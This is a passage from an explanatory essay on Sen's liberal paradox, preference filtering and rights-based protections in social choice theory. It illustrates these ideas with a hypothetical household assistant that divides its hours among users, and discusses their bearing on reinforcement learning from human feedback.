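A weighted sum may still rank a highest. If the prude's utility for b rises from 0 to 7 and nothing else changes, the totals are 16 for a, 15 for b and 10 for c. The assistant makes the prude read even though it could have satisfied all of Sen's conditions. Sen's theorem therefore understates the problem with adding up meddlesome preferences, which can override private choices even when liberty and Pareto are compatible.

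With three people, the conflict can also arise when nobody is meddlesome in Blau's sense. Suppose three housemates, Alice, Bob and Carol, each value eating pastries for breakfast at 5 units more than eating porridge. Each also thinks the others should eat porridge, and gains 3 units for each housemate who does. Their breakfasts don't affect each other in any other way.

If all three eat pastries, each has a utility of 5. If all three eat porridge, each has 3 + 3 = 6. Everyone therefore prefers that all three eat porridge, although each cares more about their own breakfast than about any one housemate's. An assistant that maximises the unfiltered sum will order the porridge, since each person who switches loses 5 and gives the other two a total of 6. Each person would then want to switch back to pastries.

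### What the rule leaves out

Saari and Petron explain the paradox differently. If the lewd person decides between b and c, the method does not use the prude's preference between them. Nor does it use the lewd person's preference between a and c. It uses only the facts that both people prefer a to b, that the lewd person prefers b to c, and that the prude prefers c to a. It would use the same facts if both people had circular preferences, ranking a above b, b above c and c above a. Such people would agree on every pair, so the Pareto principle alone would produce a circle. Saari had already proved in 2001 that every example of Sen's paradox has this structure.

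Saari and Petron prove that in every such circle, everybody suffers at least one *strong negative externality*: someone else's private choice selects the option they rank lower of two, and they rank at least one other option between those two. The prude, for example, ranks a between c and b. Saari and Petron see Sen's paradox as a model of a dysfunctional society, in which people's choices badly affect everyone. The circles disappear if a person may decide only when the choice has no such effect on anyone. Saari and Petron compare this to noise laws, which the authorities enforce only if someone complains, and to cities where wearing the wrong colour shirt may signal support for a rival gang.

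This solution lets meddlers cancel other people's rights. In the book example, both private choices have strong negative externalities, so neither person keeps the right to decide, and the method can make the prude read the book. The test also depends on which options are available. If a were not an option, there would be nothing between c and b in the prude's ranking, and the lewd person could read the book even though the prude disliked it just as much. Because the test uses only rankings, it treats disapproval the same as lost sleep, which Mill would not have done.

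Noise laws and gang colours are persuasive examples because they involve harm. They don't show that Alice's opinion about bedtimes, however strong, should limit what Bob may do.

*Liberalism and Individual Preferences* (Craven, 1982) treats liberalism as a feature of people's preferences instead of the method that combines them. Alice is liberal about Bob's bedtime if she wants him to go to bed at whatever time he prefers. If everyone takes this view of everyone else's private matters, liberty and the Pareto principle don't conflict. Suzumura found that even one person can be enough to prevent the conflict, if that person asks that the method ignore any of their own preferences that are incompatible with other people's private choices.

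More broadly, Craven argues that rights last only as long as enough people support them. Bob needs about half the voters to favour letting him decide under majority rule, or enough total utility on his side under a weighted sum. If Carol switched from disapproving of his late nights to supporting his choice with a strength of 2, the lamp would stay on, with 5 units in favour and 2 against. But Bob's right would then depend on Carol's support, so it would not be the guarantee Sen wanted. Her support is also an external preference, so a filter that removed all external preferences would remove it along with Alice's disapproval. Bob would still get his way, because only his own 3 units would remain.

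### Whether to give up the Pareto principle

Sen concluded that the Pareto principle cannot be a universal rule, although he conceded that there is something very central in the idea that a community cannot reject preferences all its members share. Chang recounts that the legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell drew the opposite lesson. They argued that any principle that gives weight to something other than people's utilities will sometimes recommend an outcome that everyone likes less than another. *Pareto Principle and Competing Principles* (Kaplow 2005) treats Sen's paradox as one example of this. Kaplow and Shavell take such conflicts as an objection to fairness and rights, because following a principle that makes everyone worse off seems perverse.

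In the book example, whether b leaves both people "worse off" than a depends on what the phrase means. Both get less of what they want overall under b, but each has an evening he likes better than the one he would have under a. If the Pareto principle is about what is good for each person, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk interpret it, and reading habits affect only the reader, then b is better for both, and the principle supports the private choices instead of conflicting with them.

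This reply can fail if the prude's feelings about the lewd person's reading lower his own well-being. He may lie awake, miserable that the lewd person has the book. Ng would count that misery for the same reason that he counts a mother's grief. If it lowers the prude's well-being by 3 units, b is still worth 8 − 3 = 5 in total and beats c, but if it lowers it by 9, the total is −1 and c wins. Counting only well-being therefore removes the prude's opinion from the sum but doesn't guarantee that the lewd person gets the book.

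Chang thinks we can keep both rights and the Pareto principle. We would follow people's preferences when they are unanimous, and apply principles of fairness only when people disagree. For this to work, people must be able to waive their rights, so that the prude and the lewd person could agree to exchange one evening's reading for another.

### Models trained on human feedback

In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) applies Sen's theorem to chatbots trained by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. In this method, raters compare pairs of a chatbot's answers. A reward model learns to predict their judgements, and further training makes the chatbot more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Mishra argues that Sen's theorem makes it impossible to align a chatbot with everyone's values in this way through a democratic process. According to Mishra, such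 a chatbot will always violate some private ethical preferences, so developers should instead build models for specific groups of users.

Mishra states the theorem correctly but illustrates it with an example that contains no conflict. Two raters, A and B, choose between three outputs about a political party:

- Output 1: the party is fascist.
- Output 2: the party is not fascist.
- Output 3: the party has a complicated agenda that fits neither description.

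Rater A strongly opposes the party but would rather stay neutral than reveal a political bias, and ranks the outputs 3, 1, 2. Rater B ranks them 2, 3, 1. Mishra argues that liberal values let B decide between outputs 1 and 3 and between outputs 2 and 3, which puts 3 above 1 and 2 above 3. Mishra then claims that this conflicts with the Pareto principle.

The example doesn't create a conflict between private choices and the Pareto principle. The raters agree on only one pair, 1 and 3, and both prefer 3. Private choices and the Pareto principle together give the ranking 2, 3, 1, so the chatbot can produce output 2 without violating either. The example also gives both private choices to B, whereas minimal liberalism requires at least two people to have one. Letting A decide between 1 and 3 wouldn't change the result, because A also prefers 3. No corrected version of the paper seems to have appeared.

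The same rankings would produce a conflict if A decided between 1 and 2 and B between 2 and 3. A's choice would rule out 2, B's would rule out 3, and the Pareto principle would rule out 1, because both prefer 3. But Mishra doesn't give A that choice, and there is no reason to treat a choice between two opposite claims about a party as private to A. If A decides between 1 and 3 instead, and B between 2 and 3, a conflict arises only if B ranks the outputs 1, 2, 3. A would then have the prude's preferences and B the lewd person's. But B thinks the party is not fascist, so it is hard to see why B would most want the chatbot to call it fascist. This ranking makes sense if the options are public statements by the raters themselves, so that in option 1 A calls the party fascist, in option 2 B denies it, and in option 3 both keep quiet. B might like to speak up but be even more eager for A to reveal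 a bias. A might prefer silence but be willing to speak if this kept B quiet. Sen's paradox then arises, because each person has a private choice about whether to speak.

If a chatbot gives every user the same answer, changing that answer for one rater changes it for everyone, so the answer is not private to anybody. This is a problem for Mishra's suggestion that a rater's own definition of harmlessness could be a private matter. A student who doesn't want to see racist language can reasonably object to a chatbot that produces it, but the objection doesn't depend on Sen's theorem.

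*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) applies a theorem about voting to this kind of training. Its proof turns an election into a training problem, with a rater for each voter and a possible action for each candidate. An algorithm is *strategyproof* if no rater can gain by misreporting their preferences. The paper proves that with k raters, any strategyproof algorithm falls short of the best policy by at least (k − 1)/k in the worst case, which is 0.9 for ten raters. A better strategyproof algorithm would yield a voting rule that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a close relative of Gibbard's theorem, shows to be impossible. Applying Sen's theorem in a similar way would also require specifying which choices are private to which raters.

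That is easiest if the chatbot can give different people different answers. Each option then has to describe what every user receives, and Alice's answers can be private to her. Sen's theorem doesn't prevent the chatbot from respecting every user's choice about their own answers, but it does mean the chatbot can't guarantee this while also satisfying the Pareto principle for all possible preferences. There is no conflict if nobody minds what the others read, so Mishra's claim that training will always violate somebody's private preferences doesn't follow.

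The theorem does apply if raters judge what other people should receive as well as what they receive themselves, and training maximises a weighted sum of everything they want. Some combinations of preferences will then lead the chatbot to override private choices. Building separate models for like-minded groups, as Mishra recommends, doesn't prevent this. Alice, Bob and Carol have the same tastes in breakfast, and an assistant built just for them would still serve all three porridge.

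## Filtering preferences before adding them up

Affection, spite and disapproval affect a shared assistant's choices only because it counts them, so a natural remedy is to take them out first. A *filter* is a rule that removes or changes some preferences before the assistant adds them up. Goodin (1995) makes a well-known case for filtering in *Laundering preferences*, a chapter of *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy*. Perverse preferences continually embarrass utilitarians, he writes, and the usual response is to use rights to protect people from them. Goodin thinks this gives up on preferences too soon, and that we should first find out whether we can launder, or filter, the perverse ones.

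### Restricting what goes in or what comes out

An *output filter* rules out certain decisions, however much people want them. Goodin points out that most rights work this way. An *input filter* excludes certain preferences before the rest are added up, and the decision is then based on the total.

Suppose Alice no longer has any feelings about Bob, so that only Carol's resentment affects the weights. Without a filter, the assistant gives Bob 9.1 of the 100 hours. With an input filter that ignores Carol's resentment, it gives him 33.3. With an output filter that guarantees everyone at least 20 hours, it gives him 20 and divides the other 80 between Alice and Carol. The guarantee limits the damage, but Carol's resentment still keeps Bob at the minimum because, as Goodin notes, perverse preferences still affect the choice among the remaining options. A guarantee can also block an innocent choice.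 If Bob is away for most of the month and wants only five hours, he still gets 20.

Goodin's argument for input filters is mainly about respect. He argues that counting a wish to degrade someone already insults that person, even if a right then keeps the wish from prevailing. He suggests that legislatures could ban insults against groups of citizens in debates, as they already ban insults between members. He admits that legislators could still vote for racist laws, so the ban would be little more than a polite fiction, but he thinks such gestures protect people's self-respect. Gestures are less useful in an assistant, because nobody sees it add up the preferences. The extra 13 hours give Bob a more practical reason to want an input filter.

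### What Carol's own preferences can justify

Goodin wants to justify laundering a person's preferences, as far as possible, by appealing to that person's own preferences. He offers several such justifications, and they work better for some versions of Carol than for others.

People's choices often misrepresent what they want, because they lack information or are swayed by how a question is framed, so Goodin would correct for such mistakes, as Harsanyi did. Carol may also have preferences about her preferences. If she is ashamed of a grudge, she would rather it did not guide decisions, and Goodin argues that we then respect her by ignoring it. Or the users may agree to tolerate one another, each giving up their meddling if the others do too. But nobody in the household has any feelings about Carol, so she would gain nothing from such an agreement.

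Goodin's most ingenious justification comes from Hegel's paradox of the master and the slave. A sadist enjoys kicking a man more than kicking a dog because society recognises the man's greater dignity. If public policy treated men like dogs, the extra pleasure would disappear. Goodin infers that the sadist's own preferences imply a preference for public policy that respects people's dignity, and that officials should act on this implied preference. But the sadist needs at most a general policy of respect, and he would presumably like an exception for himself. Carol, who wants Bob's laundry left undone, doesn't need even a general policy, because her preference doesn't depend on Bob's dignity.

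If Carol is well informed, unashamed and unwilling to make a deal, Goodin has to rely on the logic of adding up preferences at all, and he follows Harsanyi's argument that sympathy cannot support malice. Goodin accepts that we may want to launder preferences more thoroughly than people's own preferences can justify, and would then have to appeal to ideals.

### Four filters in the household

Each of the main proposals is an operation on the caring factors.

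- The *full filter* sets every caring factor to zero. Dworkin proposed it, and Harsanyi later agreed.
- The *hostility filter* sets negative caring factors to zero and keeps the positive ones, as Harsanyi recommended in 1977.
- A *reason filter* splits each caring factor according to the person's reasons and keeps only the acceptable parts. Ng's rule does this when it keeps the part of Alice's affection that affects her own happiness. Williams's suggestion that utilitarians ignore discomfort caused by irrational views is another example.
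- The *informed filter* replaces each caring factor with the one the person would have if they knew the facts and were calm.

To apply the last two, suppose that −0.6 of Carol's −0.8 comes from her belief that Bob broke her bicycle, and the other −0.2 comes from malice. Suppose also that the reason filter accepts anger at a real wrong but not malice.

| Filter | Bob's effective weight | Alice's hours | Bob's hours | Carol's hours |
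|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 37.0 | 25.9 | 37.0 |
| Full | 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Hostility | 1.5 | 28.6 | 42.9 | 28.6 |
| Reason, if Bob broke the bicycle | 0.9 | 34.5 | 31.0 | 34.5 |
| Informed, if Bob didn't break it | 1.3 | 30.3 | 39.4 | 30.3 |

Under the hostility filter, Bob gets 50% more hours than either of the others because Alice likes him, so being liked still increases a person's share. Only the full filter divides the hours evenly regardless of how people feel about each other. The informed filter's effect depends entirely on the facts. If Bob did break the bicycle and Carol's malice survives calm reflection, the filter changes nothing and Bob gets 25.9 hours.

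Filters can also change how strongly a preference counts. In Vallentyne's example, Robert and Maria will hear Bach, Mozart or Beethoven. Maria is so passionate about music that the difference between Bach and Mozart is worth 100 units to her, when 10 would be reasonable by the filter's standard. Without the filter, Maria's favourite, Bach, beats Beethoven by 650 to 610. With her preferences scaled down, Beethoven wins by 115 to 110. Beethoven is Robert's favourite, and Bach is the composer he likes least. Giving every user the same total stake, as one of the household scales did, is a filter of this kind.

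### When a filter overrides everyone

A filtered sum can choose an outcome that every user likes less than another available outcome. If users care only about how well one another's lives go, we can calculate when this can happen.

The full filter gives everybody's well-being an effective weight of 1. An unfiltered sum can produce the same effective weights if we choose the weights on the utilities suitably. To find those weights, we set each person's effective weight to 1 and solve for a. In the household this gives

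a_A = 1

a_B + 0.5 a_A − 0.8 a_C = 1

a_C = 1,

so a_B = 1.3. An assistant that ignores all feelings therefore behaves exactly like one that counts them all but gives Bob's utility a weight of 1.3. Since these weights are all positive, the filtered sum satisfies the Pareto principle. The same calculation for the hostility filter gives weights of 1, 1.8 and 1.

For any number of users, the equations are

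(I + C)^T a = 1,

where C is the table of caring factors, T means that we exchange its rows and columns, and the 1 on the right is a list of ones. If every weight in the solution is positive, the full filter never chooses an outcome when everyone prefers another. If one of the weights is negative, it can. An outcome that is slightly better for everybody else, and much better for the person with the negative weight, then lowers the sum although everyone prefers it.

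This happens if Alice cares more about Bob than about herself. Suppose her caring factor is 1.5 and Carol no longer resents him. Then a_B = 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. The full filter gives everyone 33.3 hours, but all three would prefer 27 for Alice, 39 for Bob and 34 for Carol. The filtered assistant rejects this division because Alice's own well-being falls by more than the others' rises. It likewise overrules the parent who wants to work overtime to buy a birthday present. The designer can solve both problems by letting people give away what they receive.

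Hatred can cause the same failure. Suppose two people share an assistant and each has a caring factor of −2 towards the other. Both would rather have 10 hours each than 20, because each enjoys the other's loss more than they mind their own. The weights that reproduce the filtered sum are −1 and −1, so the filtered assistant gives them 20 hours each. Few people would say it should have followed their unanimous preference.

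Filtering out meddlesome preferences can violate the Pareto principle even when nobody loves or hates so strongly. The prude and the lewd person both wanted the prude to read the book, but the filtered sum gave it to the lewd person, which no positive weights on their unfiltered utilities would have done. The three housemates who wanted one another to eat porridge will all get pastries from a filtered assistant, although all three would rather eat porridge together. Raising the weight on Bob's utility can offset Carol's resentment by restoring what the resentment subtracts from his well-being, but reweighting can't offset a preference that the prude and the lewd person share about who reads the book.

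How much this matters depends on whether people have a claim to such benefits. Vallentyne thinks they do. His procedure uses full utilities to choose among options that leave nobody worse off than the filtered choice, on the assumption that it is wrong to deny someone a benefit that requires no sacrifice from anyone. The philosopher Will Kymlicka objected that it might be nice to lend somebody your car but not wrong to refuse. Vallentyne agreed in many cases, but not where helping requires no sacrifice at all. An assistant gives up nothing of its own by choosing porridge, so it is harder for it to refuse on these grounds. It could argue that each person has a better breakfast with pastries, but nobody in the house is asking for that.

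### Dividing a utility into personal and external parts

The full filter has to separate what people want for their own lives from what they want for others, and their choices may not reveal where the line is. Suppose Carol's utility is 1.8 times her own well-being minus 0.8 times Bob's. She may have ordinary self-concern and envy Bob with a strength of 0.8, since envy in Russell's formula also raises the coefficient on a person's own well-being. Or she may feel no envy, but care a great deal about her own life and dislike Bob. She would make the same choices either way. If she is envious, the filter should remove the entire envy term, and everyone gets 33.3 hours. If she isn't, it should remove only the part about Bob, which leaves Carol with a weight of 1.8. She then gets 47.4 hours, while Alice and Bob get 26.3 each.

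Some preferences can't be separated into a personal part and a part about other people. Suppose a cooked dinner is worth 6 to Alice when Bob eats with her and 2 when he doesn't. We can try to measure her personal preference for dinner by holding Bob's whereabouts fixed, but the answer will be 6 or 2 depending on whether we assume he is there.

Vallentyne concedes that there may be no fact of the matter about what a cleaned utility looks like. He replies that a moral theory can specify its own cleaning procedure, and that we should judge the procedure by what the whole theory implies. One procedure replaces a person's utility with a measure of their resources, such as money. Another keeps the person's interests but gives them weights that don't depend on the person's tastes. The household example does something similar by assuming that well-being depends only on hours. This makes the division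 easy, but it ignores the possibility that Bob cares much more than the others about what he does with his hours.

Philosophers who identify well-being with getting what one wants face the same difficulty, because they can't count everything a person wants. Sobel (1998), in *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration*, shows this with Allan Gibbard's example of two people dividing a cake. Iago wants all of it. Desdemona would happily eat it all if the rest would go to waste, but she asks for half because she thinks an even split is fair. If we treat both requests as measures of self-interest and split the difference, Iago gets three quarters. Gibbard objects that a selfish first choice and a commitment to fairness are not on a par. If Desdemona then accepts the new division as the moral one and asks for a quarter, splitting the difference again leaves her with an eighth, and Sobel points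 out that her share eventually shrinks to almost nothing.

A filter that removes Desdemona's moral preference treats her better. Both people then want the whole cake, so equal treatment gives each of them half, which is what she originally wanted.

Removing only moral preferences isn't enough, because people also make sacrifices for their team, their country or their department. David Sobel imagines wanting to maximise the well-being of everyone called David. This wouldn't be a moral preference, but satisfying it wouldn't make his own life go better either. Other proposals say little about which preferences to count. Richard Brandt counted only "self-interested" ones, and Sobel describes James Griffin's account of the right preferences as explicitly circular.

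Mark Overvold offered a more precise test, under which a preference bears on your well-being only if what you want logically requires you to exist at the time. Alice's wish that Bob have a good day fails the test, but her wish to be there and see it passes. A wish for one's spouse to be happy also seems to pass, since nobody can have a spouse without existing, so Overvold added that the person must want the outcome because it essentially involves them. To apply the test to Alice, we could ask how much more she would value Bob's good day if she caused or witnessed it than if it simply happened, and count only the difference.

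Sobel finds counterexamples in both directions. Keeping my promises requires me to exist, but people usually see it as a duty rather than a benefit to themselves. Having my estate well managed after my death doesn't require me to exist at the time, but it may still affect how well my life went. These cases rule out an exact test of well-being, but they matter less to an assistant dividing up hours of ironing and tax returns, because it can often tell when Carol's wish is about Bob's laundry rather than her own.

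Even an exact line wouldn't exclude all spite. *Repugnant Desires and the Two-Tier Conception of Utility* (1994), an article on Griffin's book *Well-Being*, starts from the objection that many utilitarian theories count vile pleasures as contributions to a person's well-being. If Carol is delighted whenever Bob runs out of clean shirts, her delight is a feeling in her own life. Suppose such feelings make up half of her caring factor of −0.8, and pleasure in Bob's happiness makes up 0.2 of Alice's 0.5. A filter that keeps everything people feel then gives Bob a weight of 1 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.8 and only 28.6 hours. To protect him, the filter has to depend on why Carol is pleased.

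### Personal preferences that rest on external ones

Dworkin illustrated his distinction with the example of a law school that excludes black applicants, as Chang recounts. A white applicant's support for the policy is a personal preference if he supports it because he will face fewer rivals, and an external one if he supports it out of contempt for black people.

Suppose another white applicant supports the policy because he would feel uncomfortable with black classmates. His preference is about his own experience at law school, so a filter that checks only a preference's subject would let it through. But he would not feel uncomfortable if he didn't despise them. Dworkin wanted to exclude such preferences too, because he held that a preference "parasitic upon external preferences" should count no more than the external preferences behind it.

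People's most admirable personal preferences can also rest on external ones. Dworkin applied the rule to someone who wants less of a good so that others can have more. Chang objects that a planner following this rule would have to encourage such people to consume more, against their wishes. If environmentalists enjoy recycling only because of their convictions, the planner would have to ignore their satisfaction, count the time they spend as a loss, and try to get them to recycle less. In the household, Alice might prefer to leave her shirts unironed so that Bob and Carol have more of the assistant's time, but an assistant that ignores her reason will consider only that her shirts are creased.

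Chang would count people's moral convictions about how they themselves want to live, but not about how others should live. If people don't want to encounter pornography in the street, that is a reason to restrict public displays, but their disapproval of what others read at home is not a reason to restrict private reading. The rule lets Alice keep her creased shirts. It may not exclude the second applicant, who can say he is only choosing what his own lectures will be like.

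The hostility filter seems to do better here, if we extend it to personal preferences. We would ask what each person would want if they felt no contempt or malice but were as generous as they are now. The applicant would have no objection to his classmates, and Alice would still decline the ironing. A designer who prefers the full filter can get most of this benefit by letting users turn down help. The full filter would determine how many hours Alice can claim, and she could choose not to use them.

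### Outsiders, animals and justice

A full filter removes kindness along with hostility, which most affects people with no weight of their own. Suppose an elderly neighbour doesn't use the assistant, but Alice, Bob and Carol each care about her with a factor of 0.2 and have no feelings about anyone else. An unfiltered assistant gives her an effective weight of 0.6, so she gets 16.7 hours and each user gets 27.8, while the full filter gives her nothing. All three users would prefer the unfiltered division even if she already had an hour of help from somebody else.

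This is another failure of the Pareto principle, though nobody here cares more about the neighbour than about themselves. The full filter gives her well-being a weight of zero, and no positive weights on the users' utilities can reproduce that. The simplest solution is to give her a weight directly, so that it doesn't depend on whether the users like or hate her. If she counts equally, everyone gets 25 hours, and if she counts for 0.6, the result is the same as without the filter. An assistant could treat a neighbour's dog the same way if it had some idea of how well the dog's life was going.

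People also care about things that have no well-being. Sobel asks whether you would rather save 10,000 acres of rain forest or get an important boost to your career. Many people would choose the forest without thinking this is better for them. If a filter keeps only preferences about people's own well-being, their concern for the forest has no direct effect on the sum, however strong it is.

The filter also removes convictions about justice. Dworkin's argument that a utilitarian can't be neutral towards Nazism also applies to attractive rivals of utilitarianism, and Chang notes that it would exclude preferences that come from John Rawls's theory of justice. This would not matter to Desdemona, because equal weights give her the fair division she wants. But suppose Alice believes that the person who is worst off should always get help first. She disagrees with the sum itself, and the filter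 removes her disagreement before she can express it. The legal scholar C. Edwin Baker suggested a narrower rule that would exclude only external preferences that deny people's equal worth. This would keep Alice's belief but let through a good deal of intolerance, because people can think that everyone has equal worth and still want to forbid homosexuality.

Baron (1996), in *Norm-endorsement utilitarianism and the nature of utility*, proposes a filter that removes moral principles but keeps altruism. He asks which moral rules people would want one another to follow if they had no rules yet. If they could appeal to principles they already held, the reasoning would be circular. They would still have self-interested values and care about each other, so both kinds of preference count. Carol's housemates' affection for the neighbour would count, but her wish to see Bob punished would not if it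 rested on a belief that wrongdoers deserve to suffer.

In Baron's argument, most of the reason to persuade others to do good comes from altruism. Suppose you can persuade someone to do one unit of extra good for you and for each of 100 other people, and you care about each of them a twentieth as much as about yourself. Your own benefit is worth 1 to you, and the others' benefit is worth 5. In a large group, then, a full filter may discard most of what a mildly kind person wants. Mild hostility adds up in the same way, which makes it dangerous in a large office. Baron's filter gives no way to remove hostility while keeping altruism, so a designer would have to add the hostility filter to it.

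### Who chooses the filter

Filters take a decision away from users, since somebody has to decide which of their preferences count. Goodin thinks this is a mild form of paternalism, because officials who launder preferences disregard some of people's demands but don't force anyone to do anything. Carol can still dislike Bob and refuse to do his laundry herself, but she can't use the assistant's hours against him. Goodin also suggests that officials could answer to the public afterwards, when people have had time to become grateful. Carol may well be grateful to an assistant that ignored her mistake about the bicycle, but she probably won't be if she is malicious.

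The users could vote on the filter, much as Dworkin would let people vote on a constitution. If everyone in the original household votes according to their full utility, the three would rank the results as follows.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Full filter | No filter | Hostility filter |
| Bob | Hostility filter | Full filter | No filter |
| Carol | No filter | Full filter | Hostility filter |

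The full filter beats each of the other two by two votes to one. Alice likes the hostility filter least, though it is the only one of the three that counts her affection and excludes Carol's resentment. She would rather keep her 28.6 hours and five more than see Bob get so many.

A vote wouldn't give the sixth person in the group of six such protection, because the five who dislike him gain his hours without a filter and would all vote against one. Goodin expects majorities to accept limits on their own preferences partly because they may need the same protection one day. He admits that this reason doesn't apply to rules protecting some persistent minorities, and that people who tolerate those rules must be acting on moral principle.

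People may also filter their own preferences. Goodin cites anthropologists who found that Thai villagers often voted differently on public works from how they had said they would, because the community's needs came to matter more to them during the meeting. He also cites evidence that Americans who re-elect a government in good times are responding to the national economy, not to their own finances. His explanation is that selfish reasons for casting a vote are weak because a single vote almost never decides an election, whereas doing the right thing can be satisfying whatever the result. But these voters set aside their selfish preferences and keep their views about what everyone should get, while Dworkin's filter does the opposite.

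Sobel's *autonomy principle* would let each person decide which of their concerns count, provided they understand how the assistant will combine those concerns with other people's. When friends are choosing a film, "I'd like to see this one" can mean that the group ought to see it, or that the speaker is voting for it and will go along with the majority. If Desdemona knew that the procedure already accounted for fairness, she would ask for the whole cake. Someone else might prefer to support the rain forest instead. Sobel compares a theory that counts only well-being to a waiter who hears a customer order salad, asks what they would eat if health didn't matter, and brings ice cream.

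The principle lets people choose where their weight goes, but not how much they have. Suppose each member of the original household has one unit of weight to divide between supporting their own well-being and supporting or opposing Bob's. Carol could put 0.44 of hers against Bob, leaving 0.56 for herself. But if the others put all their weight on themselves, she does best by doing the same, as long as her caring factor is above −1. The same is true of Alice as long as hers is below 1. Carol's factor is −0.8 and Alice's is 0.5, so everyone supports only themselves and gets 33.3 hours, as under the full filter.

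If Carol's factor were −2, she would spend nearly all her weight against Bob, even though this would leave her almost no hours. In the group of six, none of the five who mildly dislike the sixth person gains by acting alone against him. But if each agrees to spend a fifth of their weight against him, his effective weight falls to zero.

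## Protecting private choices with rights

Instead of filtering preferences, an assistant can exempt some decisions from the sum. It gives each user a protected domain, such as what they read, when they go to bed and how they spend their own hours of the assistant's help. Within that domain, it does what the user asks. It decides everything else by maximising the unfiltered sum.

Bob had 3 units at stake in the dispute about his lamp, while Alice and Carol, who only disapproved of late nights, had 2 each. If his bedtime is in his domain, the lamp stays on, even if 40 neighbours disapprove. The assistant doesn't have to estimate how much anyone cares or find out why.

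But Carol's resentment still affects how the assistant divides the 100 hours, because the assistant still makes that decision by summing everyone's preferences. Disapproval of Bob's bedtime can also influence such decisions. Suppose the assistant does the shopping and Bob's lamp needs a new bulb. If the assistant leaves the bulb off the list, Bob loses 3 and the other two gain 4 between them. The assistant will therefore leave it off, and Bob will still have the right to switch on his lamp, but the lamp won't work. To prevent this, the designer must either extend Bob's domain to include whatever he needs to use it, or filter opinions about his bedtime out of the remaining sum.

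### Rights as limits on the options

The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a similar order of decisions in 1974. People first exercise their rights as they choose, which settles some features of the world. A group may then use a ranking of outcomes to decide the rest, "if there are any choices left to make!" (quoted in Chang). In Sen's book example, no choices are left, and Nozick accepts that the lewd person gets the book.

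*On the Libertarian Assignment of Individual Rights* (Gotoh, Suzumura and Yoshihara, 2003) quotes the economist Michael Farrell's complaint that Sen had misdescribed liberalism. Farrell thought that if two outcomes differ only in something private to Bob, a liberal would say that society has no choice to make between them, rather than that Bob should make the choice on society's behalf. He therefore grouped together outcomes that differ only in private matters. Society first chooses a group, and people's private decisions then determine which outcome in it occurs.

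The bulb is a problem for Farrell's order too. Buying it leaves open whether Bob will read until two, so how much Alice likes that group of outcomes depends on what she expects him to do. Under Nozick's order, Bob would first decide to read, and the assistant would then have to make a purchase that fits his decision.

### Rights as permitted moves

Sen's condition defines a right in terms of preferences, so it guarantees Bob whichever bedtime he prefers. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, the economist Robert Sugden and others instead describe a right as a permitted move in a game. McQuillin and Sugden (2009) call this the procedural approach in *The representation of alienable and inalienable rights*. The game's rules specify what each person may do and what results from each combination of actions, but not what anyone wants. Under this approach, Bob has a right to stay up because he controls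 the switch.

The two definitions permit different actions when an assistant is good at predicting what people want. Suppose it correctly works out that Bob would rather be asleep. Under Sen's condition, it may turn off the lamp because Bob prefers that outcome, but under the procedural approach it has to wait until he asks.

Rights over private choices also conflict when one person's private preferences depend on what another person does. Allan Gibbard (1974) imagined a conformist and a contrarian who each choose a colour for their own bedroom walls. Let Alice be the conformist, who wants the two rooms to match, and Bob the contrarian, who wants them to differ.

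| Alice's walls | Bob's walls | Who would rather have chosen differently |
|---|---|---|
| White | White | Bob |
| White | Yellow | Alice |
| Yellow | White | Alice |
| Yellow | Yellow | Bob |

Suppose each person has a right of Sen's kind over every pair of outcomes that differ only in their own walls. If Alice wants the walls to match and Bob wants them to differ, her right rules out the two combinations that don't match and his rules out the two that do, so no combination is left. This conflict arises without the Pareto principle. Gibbard proved the general theorem, set out in Suzumura's *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures* (2007), that no method can give everyone such rights for all possible preferences. Sen's minimal liberalism avoids the conflict only because it requires just one pair of options per person, and the pairs can be suitably chosen.

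If rights are permitted moves, there is no contradiction. Alice and Bob each name a colour and the assistant paints the walls. One of them will be disappointed by the combination, but each has a right only to choose their own colour. The assistant does need to set a deadline, because otherwise they could keep changing their choices and it would have to keep repainting.

The procedural approach doesn't remove the conflict with the Pareto principle, since the lewd person still ends up with the book. Gotoh and colleagues point out that its developers never claimed that it did, and that researchers later found several versions of Sen's paradox within the approach.

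### Gibbard's waiver rule

Gibbard's solution was to let people give up a right when using it would backfire. Suppose Alice has the right to replace outcome y with outcome x. Other people might respond by using their own rights, or everyone might prefer to move to another outcome. If a chain of such responses could lead from x to a different outcome that Alice likes no better than y, Gibbard treats her right as waived.

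He illustrated the rule with a second pair of decorators. Alice prefers white for her own walls whatever Bob chooses, but cares more that Bob's are white. Bob prefers yellow for his own walls, but cares more that Alice's are yellow. If both please themselves, Alice's walls are white and Bob's are yellow, though both would prefer Alice's to be yellow and Bob's white.

In that reverse case, Alice's walls are yellow and Bob's are white. Alice could use her right to paint hers white, but Bob would then paint his yellow, and she would be worse off than before. She therefore waives her right, and Bob waives his for the same reason. Gibbard's rule selects this outcome, in which both people live with a colour they dislike. Suzumura finds this hard to accept.

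Gibbard appealed to the tradition of free contract, in which people may bargain their rights away, but nobody has bargained here. An assistant that followed the rule would infer from Alice's preferences that she would give up her right, and would then paint two bedrooms in unwanted colours without asking.

The rule also resolves the case of the conformist and the contrarian. If they care only about whether the colours match, either can undo any change the other makes to get a better outcome. They therefore waive all their rights and the assistant can choose any combination, but this leaves neither with a protected say over their own walls. The economist Jerry Kelly objected that people who end up no worse off than before have not been harmed by using their rights. He proposed that people should waive a right only if using it could leave them worse off. Under that rule, nobody in this example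 waives anything, because the outcomes that Alice and Bob each want to leave are already their worst, so their rights again rule out all four combinations. Suzumura proved that neither this revision nor a more elaborate one of Kelly's can work for all preferences.

### Sen's proposal

In 1976, Sen suggested keeping the rights and letting people decide that some of their own preferences should not count. In Suzumura's reconstruction of the proposal, the first step is to combine everyone's private choices into one ranking. In the book example, the lewd person reading ranks highest, followed by nobody reading, then the prude reading.

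Suzumura calls someone a *liberal* if they want a preference of theirs to count only when it agrees with such a ranking. If the prude is a liberal, he still refuses to read the book, but he withdraws his wish to read it in the lewd person's place. The preferences that count are then no longer unanimous, and the lewd person gets the book. The prude doesn't have to work out which preferences to withdraw. Suzumura imagines a well-informed umpire who does this for people who want to respect others' rights, and an assistant could do the same.

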